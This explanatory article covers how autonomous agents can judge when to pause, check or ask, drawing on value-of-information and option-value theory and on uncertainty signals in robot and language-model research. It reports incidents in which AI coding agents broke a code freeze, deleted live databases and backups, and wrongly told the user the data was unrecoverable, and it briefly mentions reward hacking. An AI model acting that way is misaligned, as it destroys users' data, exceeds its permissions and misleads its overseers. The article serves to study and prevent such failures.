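# Slowing an agent down when its plans or goals look unreliable

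## Three ways to slow down, and when waiting pays

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include a robot that clears a table and a language model that edits code and runs commands on a company's servers. These agents work from incomplete information and can be wrong about their surroundings, the effects of their actions, or what the person they work for wants. An agent's *pace* is how much the agent changes the world per unit of time. It depends on how long the agent deliberates, how large its steps are and how often it stops.

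Whether an agent should slow down depends on more than how much doubt it has. Statisticians and economists have studied a version of this question since the 1950s. They conclude that slowing down is worthwhile when the extra time can reveal something that would change the decision, when the agent could not easily undo a mistake, and when the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents.

### The Replit deletion

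In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database that its user had told it not to touch. The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had spent nine days building an application by describing what he wanted in plain English, then declared a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands in response to empty results from its database queries. The commands erased the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Nobody at SaaStr had realised that the test and live versions of the application shared a single database.

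The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Any estimate of how much a pause would have changed is partly guesswork, because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack pointed out. The agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking" is weak evidence of what drove the commands, since it is text that a language model produced when Lemkin pressed it for a reason. Still, an empty query result can mean that the table is empty, the query contains an error, or the connection points at the wrong place. A *pause*, meaning a halt in action until more information or a person's answer arrives, would have left time to count the records or check the connection. If the agent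 had asked Lemkin, he would have firmly said no, since he had already given the warning eleven times in capital letters. The delay would have done almost no harm, because nobody was waiting for changes during the freeze.

The case is only partly an example of doubt handled badly. The agent could have obeyed the freeze without doubting its plans, and it broke the freeze again on July 20. Replit's main repair also did not depend on the agent becoming more careful. Its documentation now describes agent sessions that connect to a development database, separate from the one that holds live data. A hasty agent can still wreck the development database, but that does much less harm.

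### Where the new information comes from

An agent in doubt can think longer, take smaller actions, or stop and ask. All three slow it down, but each draws on a different source of information.

An agent that thinks longer uses computation to compare more plans, simulate their results or reread the information it has. This gives it no new facts about the world, so it helps only when the answer follows from what the agent already knows and the agent hasn't yet worked it out.

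Taking smaller steps lets an agent use feedback from the world. *Step size* is how much the agent changes, in one action or one uninterrupted run of actions, before it checks the result. An agent that has to rename ten thousand files can rename ten first and check them. The smallest steps, such as read-only queries, change nothing that matters but still return information.

An agent that stops to ask can learn from a person, who may know things that aren't in any file or sensor reading. If the agent hands over the whole decision, this is called a *deferral*.

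*Epistemic actions*, a related idea from cognitive science, uncover information or make it easier to use, while pragmatic actions advance the task itself. Kirsh and Maglio drew the distinction in 1994, and *Before Agents Decide* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. Its example is a person solving a Rubik's Cube who turns the whole cube over to see a hidden face. The puzzle is no closer to a solution, because no piece has moved relative to another, but the next move is easier to choose. The paper recommends that an agent judge whether its evidence is ready for the decision before it takes a pragmatic action.

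### What the agent is unsure about

The response that helps depends on what the agent does not know. If it is unsure about the present state of things, such as whether the table is empty or whether there is a glass behind the box, observation usually settles the question.

An agent may instead know the present state well but be wrong about what its action will do. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The call took nine seconds and removed the live database along with its backups. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reproduces the agent's later statement that it had guessed the deletion would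 affect only the staging environment, a test copy. (This too is an after-the-fact explanation.) Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. More reflection on the same guess would probably not have helped much, but checking Railway's documentation would have, because it stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Similar losses have continued. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* covers a case involving folder entries that point to other folders, which can make a deletion reach further than it appears to.

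*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats perceiving the current state and anticipating the effects of an action as separate abilities. Only 5 of the 64 benchmarks surveyed explicitly assess anticipation, so an agent can score well on most of them without being tested on how well it predicts the effects of its actions.

Finally, *goal uncertainty* is uncertainty about what the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that has to place a phone call but does not know whether its user means Bill G. or Bill C. The assistant could know everything about the telephone network and what happens when it dials, and still call the wrong one. Past calls may hint at which Bill the user means, and asking takes a few seconds.

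Across all these cases, uncertainty also differs in whether evidence can reduce it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Other uncertainty is due to chance, and no available evidence will remove it before the agent must choose. Tossing a coin repeatedly can show whether it is biased, but not how the next toss will land. Measuring either kind of uncertainty is a hard problem for an agent. The agent has a reason to wait only when its uncertainty is reducible.

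### The basic rule

In the simplest case, an agent can either take one all-or-nothing, irreversible action or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the action is worth U. The agent does not know U but has a probability distribution over it, with average E[U].

If the agent must decide now, the best it can do is act when the average is positive and refrain otherwise. That policy is worth

max(E[U], 0).

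If it can learn U first, it will act only in the cases where U turns out positive. Before it knows which case it is in, that policy is worth

E[max(U, 0)] − c,

where c is the cost of the delay. Waiting pays when the second quantity exceeds the first. Leaving c aside, the second is never smaller. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, but the reason is also easy to see directly. An agent that learns U can still do whatever it would have done without learning it, and sometimes it can do better.

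When E[U] is positive, the gain from learning equals the average loss that the agent avoids, counting the good cases as zero. Suppose U follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Set the mean at 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the act turns out harmful about 16% of the time and usually not by much. Learning U first is worth 1.08 against 1 for acting at once, a gain of 0.08. With a standard deviation of 3, the act is harmful about 37% of the time, often badly, and the gain is 0.76. A delay that costs 0.2 is a waste in the first case and a bargain in the second. The break-even point lies at a standard deviation of about 1.4.

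| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Decide now | Learn U first, before delay cost | Gain | Gain after a delay costing 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.00 | 5.06 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

More uncertainty can justify a slower pace, but it doesn't always. The agent in the row with a mean of 5 is exactly as uncertain as the one in the row above, yet it should go ahead at once, because the act is good enough on average that bad surprises rarely turn it into a loss. The case for waiting depends on how far the uncertainty extends past the point where the agent should change its decision. The last row shows that an agent inclined to refuse has as much to gain from looking further as one inclined to proceed.

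Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If every value in the first row is multiplied by ten, the mean and standard deviation both become 10. The probability of harm is still 16%, but the gain from learning rises to 0.83, which exceeds the 0.2 lost to the delay, so the agent does better to wait. An agent that pauses whenever its confidence drops below some fixed level would treat the two cases alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes confidence thresholds for language-model agents on these grounds. Its agent compares the expected benefit of a question with the effort required of the user, in applications ranging from casual games to medical diagnosis.

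The gain is generally called the *value of information*, meaning how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and to Russell and Wefald, who in 1991 applied it to an agent's decision about whether to keep thinking. In the Off-Switch Game, a model of a robot that can let a person veto its plans, the robot makes much the same comparison, with the person as its source of information about U.

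### Irreversible acts and option value

The rule assumes that nobody can undo the act. If the act can be undone, the case for waiting is much weaker. If the agent discovers U immediately after acting and can then undo everything at a loss of r, waiting can save at most r multiplied by the probability that the act was a mistake. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 3 and an undo loss of 0.1, this is less than 0.04, so the delay that loses 0.2 is no longer worthwhile, though it was before. An *irreversible action* is therefore one whose effects the agent cannot undo without an unacceptable loss, and the agent may be uncertain whether an action is irreversible. The Replit agent was wrong about whether its own deletion was permanent and, by SaaStr's account, lacked access to the documentation on rollback.

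Economists have worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible decision about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that permanently destroy a natural environment, and Claude Henry is credited with reaching the same idea independently that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version in which an owner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Land developed in the first period must stay developed in the second, but an owner who preserves it can choose again, knowing by then which use is worth more. That owner can expect the average, across possible futures, of the value of the better use in each. An analyst who uses average benefits from the start credits preservation only with the value of the use that is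 better on average, which is never larger. The difference is the *option value* (or quasi-option value) of keeping the land as it is. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored it.

Even an owner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome should hesitate to develop, because only preservation lets the owner use later information.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied the same reasoning to business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a numerical example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, and a widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. Building now has a net present value of $300, so the textbook advice is to build. Waiting a year and building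 only if the price rises has a net present value of $386.

The extra $86 is the value of learning minus the cost of delay. If the firm delayed a year and learned nothing, the project would be worth $273, so the delay alone costs $27. Learning the price before building adds $114 to that $273. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) makes the same distinction between two concepts that Fisher had treated as formally equivalent. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one waits (here the $114), and the Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net value of waiting when one will learn (the $86). The net value is the relevant one for an agent deciding whether to pause.

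Pindyck then varies the example. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue it would lose by waiting outweighs the protection against a price fall. It should also build at once if the probability of a price rise exceeds 88%. If the opportunity will be gone next year, the option to wait has no value and the textbook rule is right. The option can have a large effect when a project's value keeps fluctuating instead of settling after one year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until benefits are twice the costs.

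In Pindyck's version of the fluctuating model, a firm that loses nothing by delay never invests, however profitable the project becomes. A cautious agent that assumes it loses nothing by delay would likewise never act. Delay does have drawbacks, and stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a vehicle halts in a traffic lane.

### Two cases where waiting fails

A firm watching widget prices gets new information just by waiting, but most agents don't. Fisher states that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A coding agent that sits idle for an hour before deleting a volume wastes that hour, because it learns nothing new.

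The same formula applies when a check removes only part of the agent's uncertainty. If the agent with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 runs a check that removes only one ninth of the variance, its revised estimate will vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the gain drops from 0.76 to 0.08. The agent should then act without the check if checking reduces the payoff by 0.2, even though it is very uncertain.

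Accurate information can also be useless. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test in which a language-model agent questions a person who knows facts missing from the records, then submits a plan. A solver calculates the value of each hidden fact from the regret that can result if the agent never learns it. The test includes facts that don't change the plan, and these have no value, however unsure the agent is about them.

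Waiting also fails when an agent can learn only by acting. For example, a robot has to grasp a wet glass to find out how well its gripper holds it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by assigning a value of information to actions as well as to questions. If the user can correct an assistant's attempt, the assistant learns from the correction what the user wanted, and it may learn more from a quick attempt than from a question.

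Here a small trial is better than a pause. In the earlier example, the act's utility U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the agent can carry out a tenth of the act, learn U from the result, and do the rest only if U is positive. Even if the trial tenth is permanent, this policy is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.76, or about 1.69. Doing the whole act at once is worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.8 if it reveals nothing and reduces the value by 0.2. The trial is worth even more if the agent can reverse it.

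The trial works because the agent can do part of the act instead of all or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some conclusions about option value need modification when a developer can choose any level of development. The arithmetic also assumes that a tenth of the act is representative of the rest, which an agent may be unable to check beforehand. Some acts can't be divided at all. Railway's delete command removed the volume and its backups in one call, so the PocketOS agent could not have tried a tenth of it on the live volume, though it could have read the documentation or asked Crane.

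## How an agent can tell that a plan or goal is unreliable

The calculations for waiting treated the agent's uncertainty as known, with the standard deviation of U set at 1 or 3 in the worked examples. A real agent doesn't have this number, so its designers have to choose a signal that it can compute as it works, such as the disagreement between two models, and hope that the signal rises before a failure.

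To test such a signal, researchers usually set a threshold that triggers an alarm, then count how many failed and successful runs trigger it. An alarm on a successful run is false and would pause the agent unnecessarily. To evaluate a signal without choosing a threshold, researchers commonly use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect signal.

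### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job with some difference in their training. The models tend to agree where the training data was plentiful and to drift apart where it was thin, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more evidence could reduce:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average of the models' predictions) − average of H(each model's predictions).

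Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose a robot can pick up either of two cups. If every model gives each cup a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction and each model's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero. All the models predict that either cup will do. If half the models give the left cup a probability of 100% and the other half give the right cup 100%, the averaged prediction is still 50% for each cup, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the difference is 1 bit.

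Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, adapted this idea to large robot policies, which are trained models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These policies start with random noise and turn it into a sequence of movements step by step, following a learned velocity field. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of one policy on the same data in different orders, then added up the squared differences between their velocities, giving later steps more weight. In tests on simulated tasks and a real arm, this score caught about 63% of failures and left 81% of successful runs unflagged, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 72%. The best competing method, which checked for unfamiliar camera views, reached 64%.

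On the real arm, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each round of planning, making each round about 50% longer. Four copies raised balanced accuracy on the arm from 73% to 78% and added 251 milliseconds.

An ensemble misses errors that its members share. Two copies of one policy, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, will probably both repeat any mistake they learned from them.

### Spread among sampled actions

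Another signal requires only one model. Many robot policies plan an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements, with some randomness, so the same camera view can produce different chunks. If the sampled chunks vary widely, the policy may be uncertain about what to do.

Variance is a poor measure of this scatter, because a robot can often do a task in several distinct ways. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use *action-chunk entropy* instead. The calculation has four steps:

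1. Sample a batch of chunks for the current view.
2. Take each time step in the chunk separately and divide the space around the gripper into boxes. The width of a box is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in earlier successful runs.
3. Find the share p of the sampled positions that falls in each box.
4. Compute −Σ p log₂ p for that time step, then add up the results for all the time steps.

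Suppose four of eight sampled positions lie 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and the other four lie 10 cm to the right. Their standard deviation is 10.7 cm. Eight positions spaced evenly from 15 cm left to 15 cm right have almost the same standard deviation, 10.5 cm. With boxes 4 cm wide, however, the two tight clusters have an entropy of 1 bit and the evenly spaced positions have 3 bits. Unlike the standard deviation, the entropy score distinguishes a choice between two clear routes from a set of guesses.

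The same researchers' warning system, FIPER, pairs this score with a detector of unfamiliar images. The detector is a neural network trained on images from successful runs to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Its error grows on images unlike those it trained on. FIPER raises an alarm only when both the score and this error stay high over a short window.

FIPER sets its thresholds from successful runs alone, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past scores into a limit with a known error rate. To hold false alarms to 10% with 50 runs, the designer takes the highest score from each run, sorts the 50 values in ascending order, and sets the threshold at the 46th. A new successful run under the same conditions will exceed that threshold at most 10% of the time. The guarantee applies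 only to successful runs, so it sets no minimum for how many failures the alarm will catch.

The tests covered five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. A more sensitive threshold, which varies over the run and carries no guarantee, caught far more failures.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
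|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Either score high, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% |
| Either score high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |

These rates look worse when failures are rare. If 10 runs in 100 fail, the rule that catches 91% of failures raises about 41 alarms, of which only 9 are real. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one pauses the agent for a few seconds, but probably not if each one calls in a person.

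Action-chunk entropy also works better for some policies than for others. Used alone, it had a balanced accuracy of 74% on FIPER's five tasks but only 61% in the later tests of large policies, which also sized the boxes differently. For one of those policies the relationship was reversed, and the robot did better on tasks where its entropy was higher.

### Results that contradict the prediction

An agent that predicts the result of an action can compare the prediction with what happens. A robot can measure the distance between where it expected a block to be and where the camera shows it. A coding agent can notice that a query it expected to return a thousand records came back empty, as happened to the Replit agent. This comparison doesn't require a second model or repeated sampling.

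A mismatch between the predicted and actual result appears only after the agent has acted. That is soon enough for a small, reversible step but too late for deleting a volume. The mismatch also doesn't show whether the plan, the prediction or the sensor was wrong. And it is a useful signal only if the prediction is specific. An agent that predicts only that a delete command will run without an error won't detect a mismatch if the command successfully deletes the wrong volume.

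A robot that replans often can also compare its predictions before it moves. Its successive chunks of predicted actions overlap, so it has several predictions for the same moment, made at different times. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (Osa and Ota, 2026) computes the variance of these predictions. High variance means that new camera images keep changing the plan, so the older predictions were unreliable. If the policy keeps predicting the same wrong plan, the variance is zero and this check misses the error.

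### What a language model reports about itself

The simplest way to get a signal from a language-model agent is to ask it how likely a plan is to work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using three models that were then among the strongest and 100 programming tasks that require changes across several files. One instance of a model wrote a solution, then a second instance of the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

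| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A designer could easily correct overconfidence alone by lowering every estimate by the same rule. The low AUROC values are a harder problem, because no such rule can make the estimates separate good solutions from bad ones. The estimates made during the work were no better at warning of failure. Confidence fell over the course of 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An agent that paused whenever its confidence dropped would therefore interrupt successful runs as well as failing ones.

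Telling the inspecting model to look for bugs helped somewhat. Across the models, the share of failed solutions given an estimated chance of success of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, though with 100 tasks this may be chance. For GPT, they fell equally on both, so simple recalibration could have achieved the same result.

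Results are better on easier tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) covers 1,140 short Python problems. Every model tested overestimated its chances of success, but most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve.

A designer can also run the model several times instead of relying on what it reports. If the runs take similar steps, the plan is presumably stable. *GraphACM* (2026) compares ten runs per task in a simulated household, a simulated online shop and a set of simulated apps. Its consistency score predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811, against 0.769 for stated confidence. The method needs an environment that the agent can reset, so it can't be used to test irreversible actions on a live system, such as deleting a database.

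Agreement between runs is also ambiguous, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. *GraphACM* itself notes that failed runs can follow similar steps and score as highly consistent. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found moderate consistency even on tasks that the agent never solved.

An agent also needs the warning early enough to change course. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long research tasks. It cites an earlier result from the simulated household in which confidence at the final step had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for confidence averaged over the run. By the final step, the agent can often see whether it has completed the task, such as putting the mug on the desk.

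Even a high AUROC may have little to do with confidence. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, scored runs in the same household by multiplying together the confidence stated at each step, and got AUROC values between 0.90 and 0.96. He then replaced the confidences with random numbers and got 0.92 to 0.94, and a count of steps did better still. Failed runs there are longer, so multiplying almost any fractions gives them a lower score.

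### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between two problems that need different responses. An agent shopping for "a shirt" may report low confidence because hundreds of shirts look alike or because nobody told it the size. More searching could help it choose between similar shirts, but only the customer knows the size.

Matsnev has the agent report two numbers at each step. *Action confidence* is how likely the next action is to make progress on the request as the agent understands it. *Request uncertainty* is 0 when the request specifies everything that matters, 0.5 when it leaves at least one preference open, and 1 when critical details are missing. The agent reports request uncertainty before it picks an action, and if the number is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

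To test the method, he removed details from half the requests in the household and shopping simulations, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". In the household simulation, 94% of the requests GPT-5.1 queried were incomplete, but it queried only 48% of the incomplete ones. In the shopping simulation, it caught only 11% of the incomplete requests, and 27% of its queries were justified, which is worse than asking at random. GLM-4.7 caught 83% in the shopping simulation, and 69% of its queries were justified. Averaged over five models, the two-number method still identified incomplete requests better than a single confidence score did, but how well it works depends heavily on the model and the setting.

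Adding the second number lowered average task success from 27.8% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra reasoning the agent has to do, although a gap that small could easily be chance.

An agent can also express doubt about a goal mathematically. A reward function assigns a score to each outcome, and several different reward functions may fit everything a person has said so far. The agent can score its plan under each of them and see whether the scores differ. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space. One candidate function counts only the space gained, and another also penalises the loss of files someone may need. Emptying a cache scores 3 under both. Deleting old project folders scores 10 under the first and −20 under the second. If the agent gives the first candidate a probability of 90%, deleting the folders has the higher average score, 7. If it could learn which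 candidate is right before acting, its expected score would be 9.3, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 2.3.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models use uncertainty, describes a similar role for it in training. Modelling uncertainty about human preferences can limit *reward hacking*, in which a system finds behaviour that scores well but nobody wanted. The signal fails when every candidate reward function leaves out the same thing. If neither reward function in the example penalised lost files, both would favour deletion and the agent would have no reason to ask. Detection rates from the robot and coding tests do not apply to this signal, because those tests measure success at a task the researchers had already defined.

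### One spread, two readings

Even a well-measured signal does not settle what an agent should do about it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *HiPolicy*, built a robot policy that speeds up when its action entropy is high. It plans fine movements at short intervals and coarse movements at long ones, then samples 100 plans and fits a bell curve to each predicted action. The entropy of that curve is

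H = log(√(2πe) · σ),

where σ is its standard deviation. When average entropy is high the robot uses the coarse, fast movements, and when it is low the robot uses the fine ones. The reasoning comes from how people demonstrate tasks. They reach across a table by many different routes, but they all grasp a handle in much the same way. High entropy therefore marks casual motion and low entropy marks precise work. When the robot put vegetables on a plate, its entropy was indeed higher as it moved toward them than as it picked them up.

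In simulation, adding the entropy rule to a policy cut the average task from 139 steps to 100 and lowered the success rate from 45% to 41%. A standard policy took 133 steps. The researchers call the drop in success very small, but on one task, placing bread in a skillet, success fell from 55% to 42%.

Osa and Ota's robot moves faster when its older and newer predictions agree and slower when they differ. *FreeSpeed* (2026) describes a controller that runs fast while consecutive movements point in the same direction and slows toward the original speed as they diverge. When entropy is high, Adaptive Action Chunking shortens the robot's *commitment horizon*, the number of planned actions it carries out before it looks again and replans.

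Both readings can be right, because a wide spread of actions has two possible causes. The robot may have many acceptable actions, or it may have none that it can trust. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, separate the two with a standard identity from statistics:

total spread = average spread within a plan + spread between plans.

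The method measures only the spread around the robot's chosen plan. In one task, the robot has to put two moka pots on a stove. Some sampled plans start with one pot and some with the other, so the entropy across samples is high even though each plan is clear. The spread within the chosen plan rises only slightly. The robot succeeded 75% of the time with either measure, but it stopped to replan about 15% less often with the within-plan measure.

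Mistaking variety among plans for uncertainty can also reduce success. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a robot that replanned according to total entropy succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 51.8% for one that always replanned after 25 actions and 52.3% for one that used the within-plan measure. The within-plan measure was only slightly better than the fixed schedule, so the main benefit here came from not relying on total entropy.

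The conflict also arises partly because the groups measure different things. In their main experiments, Osa and Ota fix the policy's random input at zero, so the same view always gives the same plan. The variance they measure comes from changes in what the robot sees and cannot come from random choices between equally good routes.

None of these measures estimates how bad a wrong choice would be. Ten routes to a cup may differ by 20 cm and all be safe, while two grasps may differ by 1 cm and only one hold. The rule for waiting depends on uncertainty about the value of acting, but action entropy measures only uncertainty about which action to take. The familiarity of the scene helps in interpreting high entropy. In a scene like those in the demonstrations, a wide spread of actions probably reflects the different ways people did the task. In an unfamiliar scene, it more likely means that the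 policy is guessing, which is why FIPER requires an unfamiliar view as well as high entropy.

### A confident agent in an unfamiliar situation

FIPER raises no alarm when the view is unfamiliar but the sampled actions cluster tightly around one wrong movement, because only one of its two scores is high. This may be the most dangerous case. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues warn that large robot policies tend to behave this way, confidently carrying out erratic actions in scenes outside their training.

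The other signals can fail at the same time. Copies of a policy with the same training may agree on the wrong movement, and successive plans may repeat it. Language models from different companies can also share a mistake. Before work began on the 100 programming tasks, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study predicted whether each solution would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but were right in only 13% of those. Gemini's average estimate of its chance of success was 99%, but it completed only 22% of the tasks. An agent that slows down only when it registers doubt would have worked at full speed on nearly all of them.

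A designer can let an unfamiliar view trigger an alarm by itself, but false alarms then increase, as they did when FIPER let either score trigger one. The problem grows as robots improve, because a capable policy handles many scenes it has never seen. In the tests of large policies, the two detectors that relied on unfamiliar views flagged 42% and 46% of successful runs. A rule tied to the action avoids the problem for the worst cases. For example, an agent that must get confirmation before deleting a live volume has to stop however confident it is.

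## Spending more time on a decision

A warning signal can show that an agent's plan is unreliable, but not how long the agent should keep thinking. The earlier calculation of when waiting is worthwhile treated a check as a single step that takes a fixed amount of time. Usually information arrives in pieces, and the agent can stop after any of them. Waiting for each extra piece makes the decision more accurate but slower, which is called the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. Statisticians solved a simple version of the problem of when to stop in the 1940s, and psychologists later used their solution to model human decisions.

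### Adding up evidence

Suppose an agent has to work out which of two storage volumes, A or B, holds live data. The two are equally likely at the start. The agent can read log entries one at a time, and each entry independently points to the right volume 60% of the time.

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which George Barnard developed independently, tells the agent when to stop reading:

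1. For each clue, divide the probability of seeing it if A is live by the probability of seeing it if B is live. A clue that points to A gives 0.6/0.4, and one that points to B gives 0.4/0.6.
2. Take the logarithm, which is +0.405 or −0.405, and add it to a running total.
3. Choose A when the total reaches log((1 − e)/e), or B when it falls to minus that number. Here e is the error rate that the agent will accept.

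For an error rate of 5% the threshold is log 19, or 2.94, so one volume has to lead by about 7.3 clues. If each clue is right with probability p, the average number of clues is

(1 − 2e) · log((1 − e)/e) ÷ [(2p − 1) · log(p/(1 − p))].

The first part is the average total in favour of the right answer when the agent stops, and the part in square brackets is the average amount one clue adds to that total.

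| Clues that are right | Clues needed for 5% error | Clues needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 | 56 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 |

These figures ignore overshoot. A volume's lead is always a whole number of clues, so the agent has to continue until the lead is 8 rather than 7.3. It then reads 37 clues on average and is wrong 3.8% of the time. Rounding matters more when clues are strong. With clues that are right 80% of the time, the agent needs a lead of 3 instead of 2.1, and reads 4.8 clues on average instead of 3.2.

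Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no rule with the same error rates needs fewer clues on average than the sequential test. An agent that always read a fixed number of the weaker clues and went with the majority would need about 65 for a 5% error rate. The sequential test needs about half as many on average because it stops early when the clues agree.

The last few points of accuracy take a long time to gain. With the weaker clues, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% takes 23 more clues, which is worthwhile only if a mistake does more harm than the delay from reading about 570 clues. With the stronger clues, the threshold is about 56 clues.

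If evidence flows in continuously, the test becomes the *drift diffusion model*. The running total drifts toward the right answer at an average rate A while random noise of size c pushes it up and down, and the agent decides when the total reaches +z or −z. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the results:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

average decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²).

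With A and c both equal to 1, a threshold of 1 gives an error rate of 12% and an average time of 0.76. Doubling the threshold cuts the error rate to 1.8% and raises the time to 1.93.

Psychologists measure caution by the distance between the thresholds. But slowness alone doesn't show caution, as Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022) explain in *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*. Two groups of patients may respond equally slowly, one because its members want more evidence and the other because its members move slowly. An AI agent that takes a minute to answer may likewise be running on slow hardware.

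### Harder decisions don't always deserve more time

A harder decision takes more evidence to reach the same accuracy, but an agent with other decisions to make should not always spend longer on it. Suppose the agent earns one point for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one, and that after each choice it must wait for the time it takes to receive 150 clues before starting the next. The table gives the lead that earns the most points per unit of time.

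| Clues that are right | Best lead | Average clues read | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| 70% | 5 | 12.1 | 1.4% |
| 60% | 6 | 25.2 | 8.1% |
| 55% | 5 | 23.2 | 27% |
| 52% | 3 | 9.0 | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Easy decisions are quick because a few clues settle them. Nearly hopeless decisions should also be quick, because the agent could read for a long time and still do little better than guessing. The agent should deliberate longest on decisions of medium difficulty. Bogacz and colleagues show that in the continuous model, deliberation lasts longest when the best achievable error rate is about 18%, and that deciding then takes about a fifth as long as the wait between decisions.

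Deliberation time shows the same rise and fall when the agent is penalized for each second and each mistake. If a mistake is as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, the longest worthwhile deliberation is about 136 seconds, at an error rate of 13.5%. Increasing the penalty for mistakes lengthens deliberation on decisions that evidence can settle, but the agent still gains nothing by reading uninformative evidence.

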